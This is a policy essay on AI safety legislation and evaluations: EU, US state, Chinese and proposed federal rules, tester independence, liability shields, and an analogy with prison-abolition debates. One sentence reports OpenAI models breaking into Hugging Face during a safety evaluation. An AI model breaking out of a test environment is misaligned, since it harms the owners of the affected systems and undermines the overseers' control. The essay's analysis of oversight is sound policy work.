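Approval can attract cautious buyers, but a law can also expand the use of AI by rewarding developers, even if customers never hear about the tests. It may protect a certified developer from lawsuits or replace many sets of state rules with one.

A law's effect depends on what happens when a model fails, what the developer gains when it passes, and who pays the tester. The table shows this for five laws, California's failed bill SB 813, the U.S. House's pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and a proposal that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in November.

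| Rule | Status | If a model fails | What passing earns | Who pays the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can restrict it or fine the developer | Access to 27 countries | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer must disclose the risk but can usually release the model | Nothing extra | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as California | Nothing extra | Developer |
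| China's rules for public services | In force | No public launch | Nationwide launch | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if disaster is near | Nothing extra, but one national standard replaces state rules | Developer |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | No certificate | Shield from lawsuits | Developer |
| Connecticut's pilot | From July 2027 | No certificate | Help in court | Usually the developer |
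| Amodei's proposal | Not yet a bill | The government can block release or training | Permission to continue | Depends on who does the testing |

### Europe, California and New York

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has generally required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

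The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before selling a model. They arrange their own tests, and the Commission can intervene later. Compliance gives them access to about 450 million people, but most of that market would have been open without the Act. The Act therefore widens use only if it reassures buyers or saves developers from satisfying a different law in each country.

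California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

Both laws rely heavily on rules that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 companies' frameworks, observes that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into its reporting requirements. A developer with an undemanding framework can follow it fully without ever blocking a model. The state laws also give developers nothing that would attract many new uses, so they probably have almost no effect on total use.

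### China's approval system

China has required approval for many public AI services since August 15, 2023. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

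Under technical requirements published in 2024, the company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The company can do this testing itself or hire someone, and officials then review the service. Unusually for a safety rule, a model can fail by refusing too many permitted questions.

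The requirements list 31 risks, starting with content that challenges socialist values or the state. The others include discrimination, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers. China's experience is therefore a better guide to how compulsory approval affects a market than to how well tests for dangerous abilities work.

The regulator counted 64 services that had completed the process by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024. The total had passed 600 by late 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official statistics on internet use, counted 249 million generative AI users in December 2024 and 602 million a year later.

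The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not of refusals, so nobody outside it knows the approval rate. Some delays are public. Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until August 31, when the first group of services received approval. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator was holding up AI features Apple and Alibaba had prepared for iPhones in China.

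Baidu said Ernie Bot answered more than 33 million questions on its first day of general release. Many of the same people would have used the chatbot in the spring if they could, so approval does not deserve credit for the surge. The growth to 602 million users is also weak evidence that approval increases use, because chatbots spread quickly in countries that did not require approval, and Chinese developers released much better and cheaper models during 2025. But China's experience shows that use can grow very fast under compulsory approval.

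A company that builds an app on an approved model can usually complete a simpler local registration, and 105 apps and features had been registered this way by the end of 2024. Fewer of these apps would exist if each needed a full assessment. But without an approval system, they would not have needed to register at all, so the shortcut mostly reduces the number of uses the system blocks.

### The FRONTIER Act

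Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with bipartisan support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then.

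The bill's strictest rules are for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a private tester, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

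The testers would accept a company's safety measures if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model's expected benefits doubled, it could carry twice the expected catastrophic harm and still pass. That may be a reasonable way to weigh risks, but it also means that a popular model could pass with a danger that would make a niche model fail.

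When a tester finds a weakness, it recommends fixes. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the tester then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that fail to hire a tester, give it access or file reports. It sets no direct fine for rejecting a recommended fix, though the Commerce Department could write rules that make some fixes compulsory.

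A tester that found a present or impending catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would therefore let the government stop a model in an emergency, but a company could still sell one with known, less urgent weaknesses.

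Even this protection would take time to take effect. A company would not have to hire a tester until at least 90 days after it reached the top size category, and companies already in that category would have until a year after the department licensed the first tester with room for clients. The department would also have about six months to write the licensing rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a similar problem in another proposed framework, in which a government centre would test each model before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline, so the test would restrict developers only if the centre had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

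### Protection from lawsuits

SB 813 would have protected developers from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm they cause, if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut passed a weaker version in 2026. Under its pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private testers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI.

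Suppose a developer could earn $50 million by selling a model to hospitals. It expects the model to cause $80 million of harm to patients, or $60 million if it tests and fixes the model. Assume that without protection, the developer would have to pay for all the harm.

| Rule | Profit before damages | Damages the developer expects to pay | Does it sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, full liability | $50 million | $80 million | No |
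| Test, full liability | $50 million | $60 million | No |
| Test, half the damages | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Test, complete shield | $50 million | $0 | Yes |

If testing had reduced the harm to $40 million, the developer would have sold the model even under full liability. A shield therefore adds only sales where the expected damages after testing still exceed the profit. A legislature should worry about these sales most, because patients bear harm that the developer doesn't pay for.

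Some of these sales may still be worthwhile. If the hospitals and their patients gained $30 million more than they paid, the total benefit would be $80 million, compared with $60 million of harm. Courts can also award more than the harm done, and a developer may stay out of a market because it can't predict how they will rule. A shield would then allow some useful sales along with some harmful ones.

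At present, a shield from lawsuits would probably lead to few new uses, because developers already sell frontier models to hospitals, banks and the public without one. It could have a much larger effect if courts began to award large damages. The shield could also make existing uses more dangerous, because a developer that is protected once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it.

The best argument for rewards like these is that developers may refuse to be tested without them. Fathom, the non-profit that backed SB 813, describes Connecticut's scheme as voluntary. A company that volunteers must show outsiders its confidential work and risk a bad result, so it will want something in return. Supporters also say that private testers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. But a legislature that can require testing doesn't need to offer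 a shield to get developers to cooperate, as the FRONTIER Act shows.

### One approval, government contracts and fewer sellers

The FRONTIER Act offers developers a different benefit. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

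A single approval can widen a product's use if separate approvals would have kept it out of small markets. If each state charged $2 million for its own test, a developer would skip any state where it expected to earn less than that. But a frontier developer can earn far more than $2 million in almost any state, and current state laws don't require approval. Replacing those laws with a single approval would save developers some legal work without bringing in many customers.

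Government contracts could have a larger effect. American agencies generally require cloud computing products to have a security authorization through a programme called FedRAMP, and other agencies can reuse that authorization. If governments bought AI in the same way, passing one test would give a developer access to many large customers. Total use would grow only if some of those agencies would otherwise have bought no AI.

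Compliance costs can also change who sells AI without much effect on how many people use it. A yearly bill of $20 million is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Suppose ten developers have 1,000 customers in total, and the three largest serve 900 of them. If the cost drives out the other seven and 80 of their 100 customers switch to the big three, the number of sellers falls by 70% and the number of customers by 2%. Twenty hesitant customers who bought because the test reassured them would make up the loss. But use could fall further if the three remaining companies raised their prices.

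The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from its most expensive duties. The exemption creates another gap, because the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model could fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

### Who chooses the tester

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A certifier known for being strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

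Choice is a problem even if every tester is honest. Suppose that each of Connecticut's five testers would mistakenly pass a certain unsafe product 20% of the time. A developer that could try all five, and keep quiet about the failures, would get at least one pass this often:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The real chance would be lower, because the testers would tend to notice the same faults. But the developer could raise its chances by going to the most lenient tester first.

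There is good evidence on this from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. AI tests would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings.

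The FRONTIER Act has some protections against lenient testing. Testers would have to prove they are independent of the AI industry and send each report to the government at the same time as to the developer, which would make it hard to hide a failure. The Commerce Department could order a second assessment to check the first. A tester could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the tester had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable fix.

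The developer would still decide which tester to hire next time. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so a tester that served all of them equally would lose about a fifth of its income if it upset one and wasn't hired again. The bill also protects licensed testers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct. Few companies might accept the work without that protection, because one disaster could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless testing.

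The Institute for Law & AI would prefer a requirement that developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to test carefully. It could also charge more for dangerous uses, whereas certification usually treats everything above the pass mark the same. If no insurer would cover a model, compulsory insurance would have the same effect as refusing a licence.

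Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, an insurer bears only 1% of a disaster that costs $100 billion, and it has little financial reason to worry about the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself because there are so few developers. That would remove the conflict of interest over fees, but the government would need enough skilled staff.

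### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's plan would give the government more power to restrict AI than the FRONTIER Act would, and it offers developers fewer rewards. He wants government agencies, or private organizations they license, to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. It would have to follow a defined procedure but could act before a catastrophe was close. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this something close to a licence to train.

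Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so the wait would not directly reduce sales, but it would delay later models and the new users they might attract.

He rejects the two main rewards in the other proposals. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

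Anthropic could still gain from such a law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has compared it to the technical inspections that aircraft must pass, and early airlines wanted federal rules partly to win passengers. Compulsory testing would also make competitors pay for testing that Anthropic already does. But the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a lot to risk for a marketing advantage.

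Amodei's plan would probably lead to fewer new uses than a law with a liability shield, and it could block more. It may also be harder to pass. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the auditing rules in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill offered them a single national standard in return.

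## Whether partial measures displace stricter limits

Amodei's plan is stricter than the FRONTIER Act but may be harder to pass. Legislators often settle for the weaker law in such cases. That law may be a first step towards the stricter one, or it may remove the pressure to go further. In the second case, the weaker law can do harm even without attracting new users, because a limit that would have reduced use is never passed. Opponents of American prisons have argued about this problem for decades.

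### Gorz and the abolitionists' test

In the 1960s, some French socialists refused to fight for better wages because they feared that comfortable workers would never overthrow capitalism. The philosopher André Gorz thought this left them waiting for a revolution that was not coming. He proposed "non-reformist reforms", which start from what people need instead of what the existing system can easily accommodate.

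Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, find Gorz's standards for a non-reformist reform ambiguous but identify some recurring themes. Such a reform is part of a larger plan, people win it through their own pressure, and it leaves them with more power to win the next one. A raise that workers win in a hard strike therefore differs from the same raise granted by an employer, because the strikers have learned that they can do it again.

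Gorz accepted that the system could absorb any reform if nobody followed it up. "The risk must be run," he wrote, "for there is no other way." This makes his idea hard to use as a test, since nobody can be sure when a law passes whether anyone will follow it up.

Prison abolitionists, who want to end imprisonment, have tried to make the idea more precise. In *Reforms for Radicals?*, Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022) write that abolitionists aim to take "resources, legitimacy, and power" away from the criminal legal system. They look for reforms that shrink the system, depart from the usual ways of organizing society, give power to the people most affected, repair past harm, and improve those people's lives or at least do not worsen them. They expect few reforms to do all five.

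Critical Resistance, an abolitionist organization, publishes a poster thatassesses measures partly by whether they reduce the number of people under state control and the reach of prisons in everyday life. Closing a prison without replacing it passes, while building a more humane prison or using electronic monitoring fails.

The evidence on alternatives to prison supports some of these verdicts better than others. Most people on immigration monitoring would probably have been free without it, so the suspicion of monitoring is reasonable. The poster's warning that states will fill any prison they build has less support, since the best national study found that building prisons after court orders added very few prisoners. Michigan's payments for probation also do poorly on the test, although they probably kept many people out of prison, while leaving them under state control.

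### Surplus legitimacy

In *Dignity Defied*, Simon (2025) argues that prisons survive so many scandals partly because punishment has a "surplus of legitimacy" that other tools of government lack. He attributes this surplus to five beliefs Americans hold, which he calls myths: that punishment repays a debt, that it reforms people, that it controls a racial threat, that it removes the dangerous, and that punishing minor disorder keeps neighbourhoods safe. When a scandal discredits one belief, officials can rely on the others.

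His main example is California, which the Supreme Court ordered in 2011 to reduce its prison population. The state stopped sending many people to prison for minor felonies, which moved it away from the belief in punishing disorder. But critics had attacked California for locking up people who weren't dangerous, so the belief in removing dangerous people survived. Governors also talked more about rehabilitation, a word Arnold Schwarzenegger had already added to the prison department's name without substantial new money for programmes.

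Simon thinks California could have released many older prisoners who were serving long sentences and were unlikely to reoffend. Instead, the state mostly changed the rules for future offenders. If he is right, this milder reform helped the state avoid a bolder one.

He admits that his answer is speculative. California's prison population fell by 20% between 2000 and 2018, which he counts as a modest change that left the system's legitimacy intact. It seems that only a transformative fall would have counted against the theory. He also doesn't show that California would have released the older prisoners if the milder reforms had been unavailable. Governors who feared victims' groups might have fought the court for longer.

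### The cost of holding out

In *Promise or Peril?*, the law professor Rachel Barkow agrees with abolitionists that American prisons are dreadful. But she thinks many abolitionists are wrong to oppose partial reforms, because they risk leaving people in prison for the sake of abolition, which will probably never happen.

In 2014 California's Proposition 47 reduced some drug and theft felonies to misdemeanours. The abolitionist Ruth Wilson Gilmore criticized support for it because she thought it reinforced the idea that other people deserved prison. The measure freed almost 4,700 people within three years. Some abolitionists also opposed the First Step Act of 2018, which reduced repeated gun sentences. It gave about 3,000 people with crack cocaine sentences earlier release dates and let prisoners ask judges directly for compassionate release. Judges granted 1,805 such requests in the 2020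 fiscal year, during the pandemic.

A rough sum shows what the bet involves. Suppose that Proposition 47 made it less likely that California would later pass a bolder law releasing 50,000 people convicted of more serious crimes. Opposing the proposition would have freed more people on average only if it raised the bolder law's chance of passing by more than this:

4,700 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 9 percentage points

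Nine points is a lot for a law that few politicians support, and the 4,700 people would have had to stay in prison while its outcome was undecided.

However, Proposition 47 and the First Step Act both passed, so the abolitionists' opposition did not keep those prisoners in prison. Proposition 25 is a clearer example of a lost reform. It would have replaced cash bail with assessments of each defendant's risk, but Californians rejected it in 2020. Critical Resistance had urged people to vote against it, but so had the bail industry, which had much more money.

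Barkow also gives an example of small steps leading to larger ones. Federal officials first made modest cuts to crack sentences and found that the people released early did not reoffend more often. They then reduced sentences for all drug crimes, which let more than 30,000 people out about two years early, and Congress went further in the First Step Act. The early cuts produced evidence for the later ones, much as the Steikers think death-penalty cases gave courts practice with rules they later applied elsewhere.

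In *Reforming Abolition*, Fryer objects that "non-reformist reform" is as vague as "abolition", and that relying on it leads people to reject changes that would help prisoners now. For example, a strict abolitionist might have opposed the crack cuts in advance because they left most of the drug war in place, but the cuts turned out to be the kind of step Gorz wanted.

### The closing of the mental hospitals

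Barkow also warns about what happens if abolitionists win. In the mid-twentieth century, reformers wanted to close America's large state mental hospitals and care for patients in their own communities. The hospitals' population fell by 80%, or more than 440,000 people, between 1955 and 1985.

Most of the planned community care was never provided. Congress had aimed for 2,000 local mental health centres, but fewer than half were built. Many of those that opened offered services such as marriage counselling to people who had never been in a mental hospital, a problem also seen with alternatives to prison. Only a fifth of the long-term patients who left state hospitals found a supportive place to live and get treatment. By the early 1980s, former mental patients made up between a third and a half of homeless people, and others ended up in nursing homes or jail.

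The reformers assumed patients would return to welcoming families. They also talked as if drugs could cure almost everyone, and gave little thought to people who needed full-time care. Barkow fears that abolitionists are making a similar mistake by focusing on crimes that come from poverty and neglecting those that come from greed or cruelty. She expects that voters would demand prisons again if the promised social spending didn't arrive.

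This failure is a strong reason not to close an institution before its replacement exists. It is weaker evidence that abolition is politically impossible, because reformers did close most hospital beds. Outside institutions, people with intellectual disabilities generally did much better than people with severe mental illness. The failure also does not show that gradual reform would have worked better, since a legislature that refused to pay for clinics might also have refused to pay for better hospitals.

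### The case against AI evaluations

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, makes an argument much like the abolitionists'. The adviser thinks AI evaluations are so harmful that they should get no further investment, and gives three main reasons.

The critic thinks evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading AI experts have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is. The critic therefore thinks companies should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. Under evaluations, they may continue until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. Outside evaluators can't prove safety either, and the UK AI Security Institute says its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as "safe".

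Evaluations also draw money and talented people away from campaigns for binding limits. In its published plan for reducing risk, Apollo Research assumed that laws would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The critic replies that no such laws existed, so people should have worked on getting them first.

Finally, the testers depend on the companies, which decide who can test a model, when, and what the testers may publish. The chief executive of METR, an organization that tests AI models, told 80,000 Hours that METR's early work did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because it had signed confidentiality agreements and lacked formal permission to raise the alarm. The critic reports hearing from insiders that testers who publicly criticize a company could lose access to its models. In Gorz's terms, such a test is more like a raise an employer grants than one workers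 win by striking, because the company can withdraw it.

The critic recommends funding ControlAI instead, so the argument also promotes a rival organization. But Leicht, who regards evaluations as a cornerstone of good AI policy, raises a similar worry in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He fears that people are getting used to doing nothing about alarming evaluation results. If a company publishes such a result, releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite that release as a reason to ignore the next warning.

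That would often be bad reasoning. If ten models each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, all ten would probably turn out harmless:

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Ten quiet releases would therefore be weak evidence against the warnings. But politicians may still find the argument persuasive, and Leicht thinks testers encourage it by publishing frightening findings without saying what to do about them. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. He also suggests separating warnings about the current model from warnings about where the technology is heading, so that people can later check whether the warnings were false alarms.

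Leicht wrote that no country required new models to achieve particular results before release, which was largely right outside China. China did require this of many public chatbots, though its tests focus on political content and ordinary harms.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) is about who gets to decide. Technical standards normally come from agreement among experts, often reached through a recognized body. AI evaluations often lack such agreement, and the companies that sell the models help design them. Yet officials and companies talk about evaluations as if they were standards. In June 2025, for instance, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work.

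Abdu and Jacobs argue that this shifts authority to AI specialists from regulators and from people who know about subjects such as privacy or consumer protection. Something similar happened in the overcrowding lawsuits, where judges took their idea of an adequate cell from the corrections profession. But Abdu and Jacobs study how people talk about evaluations, and they don't identify a stricter rule that a legislature dropped because evaluations were available.

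### The replies

Defenders of evaluations reply that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that testers helped get some of them passed. But these laws leave most release decisions to developers, so the reply is less convincing as an answer to the claim that there are no limits.

A better reply is that somebody has to work out how to test a model before a law can require it to pass. Otherwise, legislators would have to create a powerful agency and trust it to invent the tests later, which takes more political will. If testers already exist, the law only has to make companies use them and abide by the results. A campaign for a complete ban depends less on testing, but a ban on only dangerous models would still require a way to recognize them.

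The defenders point out that in countries such as the United States and Britain, a new product is usually legal until legislators decide otherwise. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want AI regulated, and evaluations give them evidence.

The burden of proof depends on the law, though both sides sometimes treat it as a feature of the tests. A drug trial is also an evaluation, and US law bars a company from selling a new drug until the trial satisfies the FDA. The same test of an AI model could be used under a law that allows release by default or one that forbids it by default.

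American drug law moved in stages from allowing sales by default to requiring approval first. A 1906 law banned mislabelled medicines but did not require testing. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected, usually within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

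The weaker 1938 law helped bring about the stronger one. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used it to keep thalidomide off the American market, which showed what a regulator could do with the power to reject a drug. In this case, a partial measure did not permanently displace a stricter limit.

But the process took 56 years and depended on two disasters. That pace is tolerable if the first AI disaster resembles a poisoned medicine, because a country can recover and pass a better law, but not if the first disaster could kill everyone. Much of the disagreement about evaluations is about how severe the first disaster could be, which evidence about evaluations can't settle.

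The defenders' answer on independence is weaker. They say few people understand frontier AI, so testers and developers will inevitably hire from the same small group, as financial regulators and banks do. Even if that excuses the shared staff, it doesn't justify letting a company choose what its testers may publish. A law could fix this by guaranteeing testers access.

### What happened in 2026

The critic believed that no outside evaluation had ever led a company to block, delay or restrict a model. This was roughly right, apart from Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4. But in 2026 developers delayed, restricted or stopped several models because of their own tests, so people had not become completely used to ignoring bad results.

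People at AI companies also called for a slower pace that year. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

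Evaluation findings may have contributed, and the timing fits the defenders' account but does not prove it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation in the same month as the letter, and Astra received its Critical rating shortly before or around the time of the September call. But the letter was about AI that helps to build AI, which employees can see at work without reading an evaluation. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

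The bills in Congress are better evidence for the defenders. The three most serious ones would all let the government block dangerous models. As the defenders predicted, the sponsors are trying to attach consequences to tests that already exist.

The same bills may also be evidence for the critic's view. None had become law by early December, and all would regulate frontier development instead of banning it. Amodei opposes a general pause. A legislator who might have voted for a pause can now vote for testing and feel that the problem is being handled. The FRONTIER Act would also displace stricter limits directly, by stopping states from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk.

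Evaluations probably did not prevent a ban, though, because there is little sign that one was close. Leicht thinks evaluations won support partly because they seem neutral and place little burden on industry. Some supporters who liked them for those reasons would not have funded a campaign to shut the industry down. Akbar (2023) writes that non-reformist reforms embrace conflict instead of neutrality, so an abolitionist might see this support as a bad sign.

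An example with invented figures shows how much displacement it would take for testing to do more harm than good. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody tests or restricts it. Testing alone reduces this to 9.5%, and a strict limit would reduce it to 2% with or without testing. If nobody tested models, the strict limit would have a 10% chance of passing. The overall risk would be:

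(0.10 × 2%) + (0.90 × 10%) = 9.2%

With testing, the risk is the same if the strict limit's chance of passing drops to 4%:

(0.04 × 2%) + (0.96 × 9.5%) = 9.2%

Testing would therefore make people less safe only if it cut the strict limit's chances by more than half. If it instead raised those chances to 15%, the risk would fall to about 8.4%. But if testing did almost nothing to reduce risk by itself, even a small drop in those chances would outweigh its benefit.

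Given the events of 2026, evaluations are more likely to have brought binding limits closer than to have pushed them away. The argument is strongest for a government power to block models, which the bills contain, and weakest for a ban, which they don't.

### Four AI measures under the abolitionists' test

The abolitionists ask whether a measure reduces a system's money, powers and reach. The table covers the same question for the companies that develop frontier AI.

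| Measure | Money | Power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with no consequence | No reduction, and a good result may attract buyers | Developer still decides | No reduction |
| Licence | Lost sales from rejected models, possible gains from approved ones | Government decides on release | Smaller only if it blocks more use than it attracts |
| Waiting period | Later income from future models | Developer loses some control over timing | Slower growth, but no ceiling |
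| Cap on computing power | Less income if the cap is tight | Government sets the maximum | Depends on what the cap covers |

A test with no consequence clearly fails. A legislature could still make it useful by attaching a consequence later, but the same is true of many measures that never become useful.

A licence is harder to judge. It takes an important decision away from the developer, the kind of shift in power Gorz looked for, but it may also make hospitals and banks more willing to use frontier AI, which could enlarge the industry. Drug approval would fail the abolitionists' test on reach for the same reason if it made people more willing to take medicines, even though it protects patients. The test therefore suits someone who wants less frontier AI but doesn't suit someone who mainly wants it to be safer.

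Amodei's waiting period would slow future growth without affecting current use. If each new generation of models otherwise took 180 days and the wait added a full 90, the time between generations would increase by half. The delay would be shorter if developers used the wait for other necessary work.

A cap on computing power comes closest to passing, but a cap on training would not limit how many people use the finished model. The cap would also weaken over time. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to train an equally capable model, a cap of 10^26 operations would after three years allow a model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations to train today. The government would have to halve the cap every year to hold the limit on capability constant.

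## Where the comparison with prisons breaks down

Several differences limit what we can learn about AI from prisons. One is that a cap on computing power would have to restrain companies that compete to grow, whereas state prisons don't compete for inmates. Some of these differences make safety measures less likely to expand AI use, and others make them more likely to.

### Who decides

A state writes its own criminal law, pays for its own cells and can refuse to build more. When California's legislators approved new prisons but didn't fund them, nobody else built them. By contrast, if OpenAI holds back a model, its customers can turn to Anthropic or Google.

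Competition therefore reduces the effect of testing a single model, whether the model passes or fails. If it fails, many of its customers will use a rival's model, so the test prevents fewer uses than it seems to. If it passes, some of its new customers will have switched from a rival, so the test also adds fewer uses than it seems to. A licensing law for the whole industry would have larger effects because customers could not avoid it by switching.

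AI also has buyers, and a good test result can persuade them. The closest equivalent in the penal system is the judge who sends more children to a programme because it looks humane. The child has no say, and some AI users have little. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI use at work in the United States and Europe and found that use depends closely on whether employers encourage it. Patients rarely choose their hospital's software, so a test that reassures the hospital can expand use among people who never agreed to it.

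### Harm and benefit

Prison growth harms the people inside, though it may protect others by preventing crime, as Levitt found.

AI growth usually begins with a benefit to the user. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, counting people who never used it. That is about 55 and 34 minutes of a 40-hour week. Industries that used more AI also had faster productivity growth, but this doesn't show that AI caused it. The researchers found no clear effect on employment.

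A safety test that adds AI users has therefore not necessarily failed, whereas a prisoners' lawyer whose lawsuit adds prisoners has.

### AI use before and after the rules

Unlike American imprisonment before its boom, AI use was already climbing before any Western government required developers to test frontier models, so less of its growth can be attributed to the rules. In August 2024, a year before the EU's duties began, 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a study cited in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

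Microsoft uses data from its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the world figure at 15.1% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second. The figure reached 17.8% in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and 18.8% by the second quarter, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. The measure counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses AI all day.

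The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so these figures allow a rough comparison of countries with and without such duties.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 4.6 points |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 points |
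| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 6.9 points |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% | 42.2% | 5.8 points |
| Average of 12 EU countries | 32.1% | 34.5% | 37.3% | 5.2 points |
| Average of 11 other countries | 36.4% | 38.6% | 41.3% | 4.9 points |

The averages cover the 25 countries with the highest use in early 2026, except the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, where use rose by more than 10 points. With those two included, the average rise outside the EU was 5.9 points. The average rise in the EU was therefore slightly larger than elsewhere without those two countries, and slightly smaller with them. Use also varied widely under the same EU law, from 30.2% in Italy to 48.4% in Ireland.

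This is some evidence against a large effect in either direction, but the comparison has serious limits. Developers sell much the same models everywhere, so a test they run because of EU law also affects the models Americans use. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, and all these figures are from before then. The list also leaves out countries with low use, which are the ones to check for rules that held AI back.

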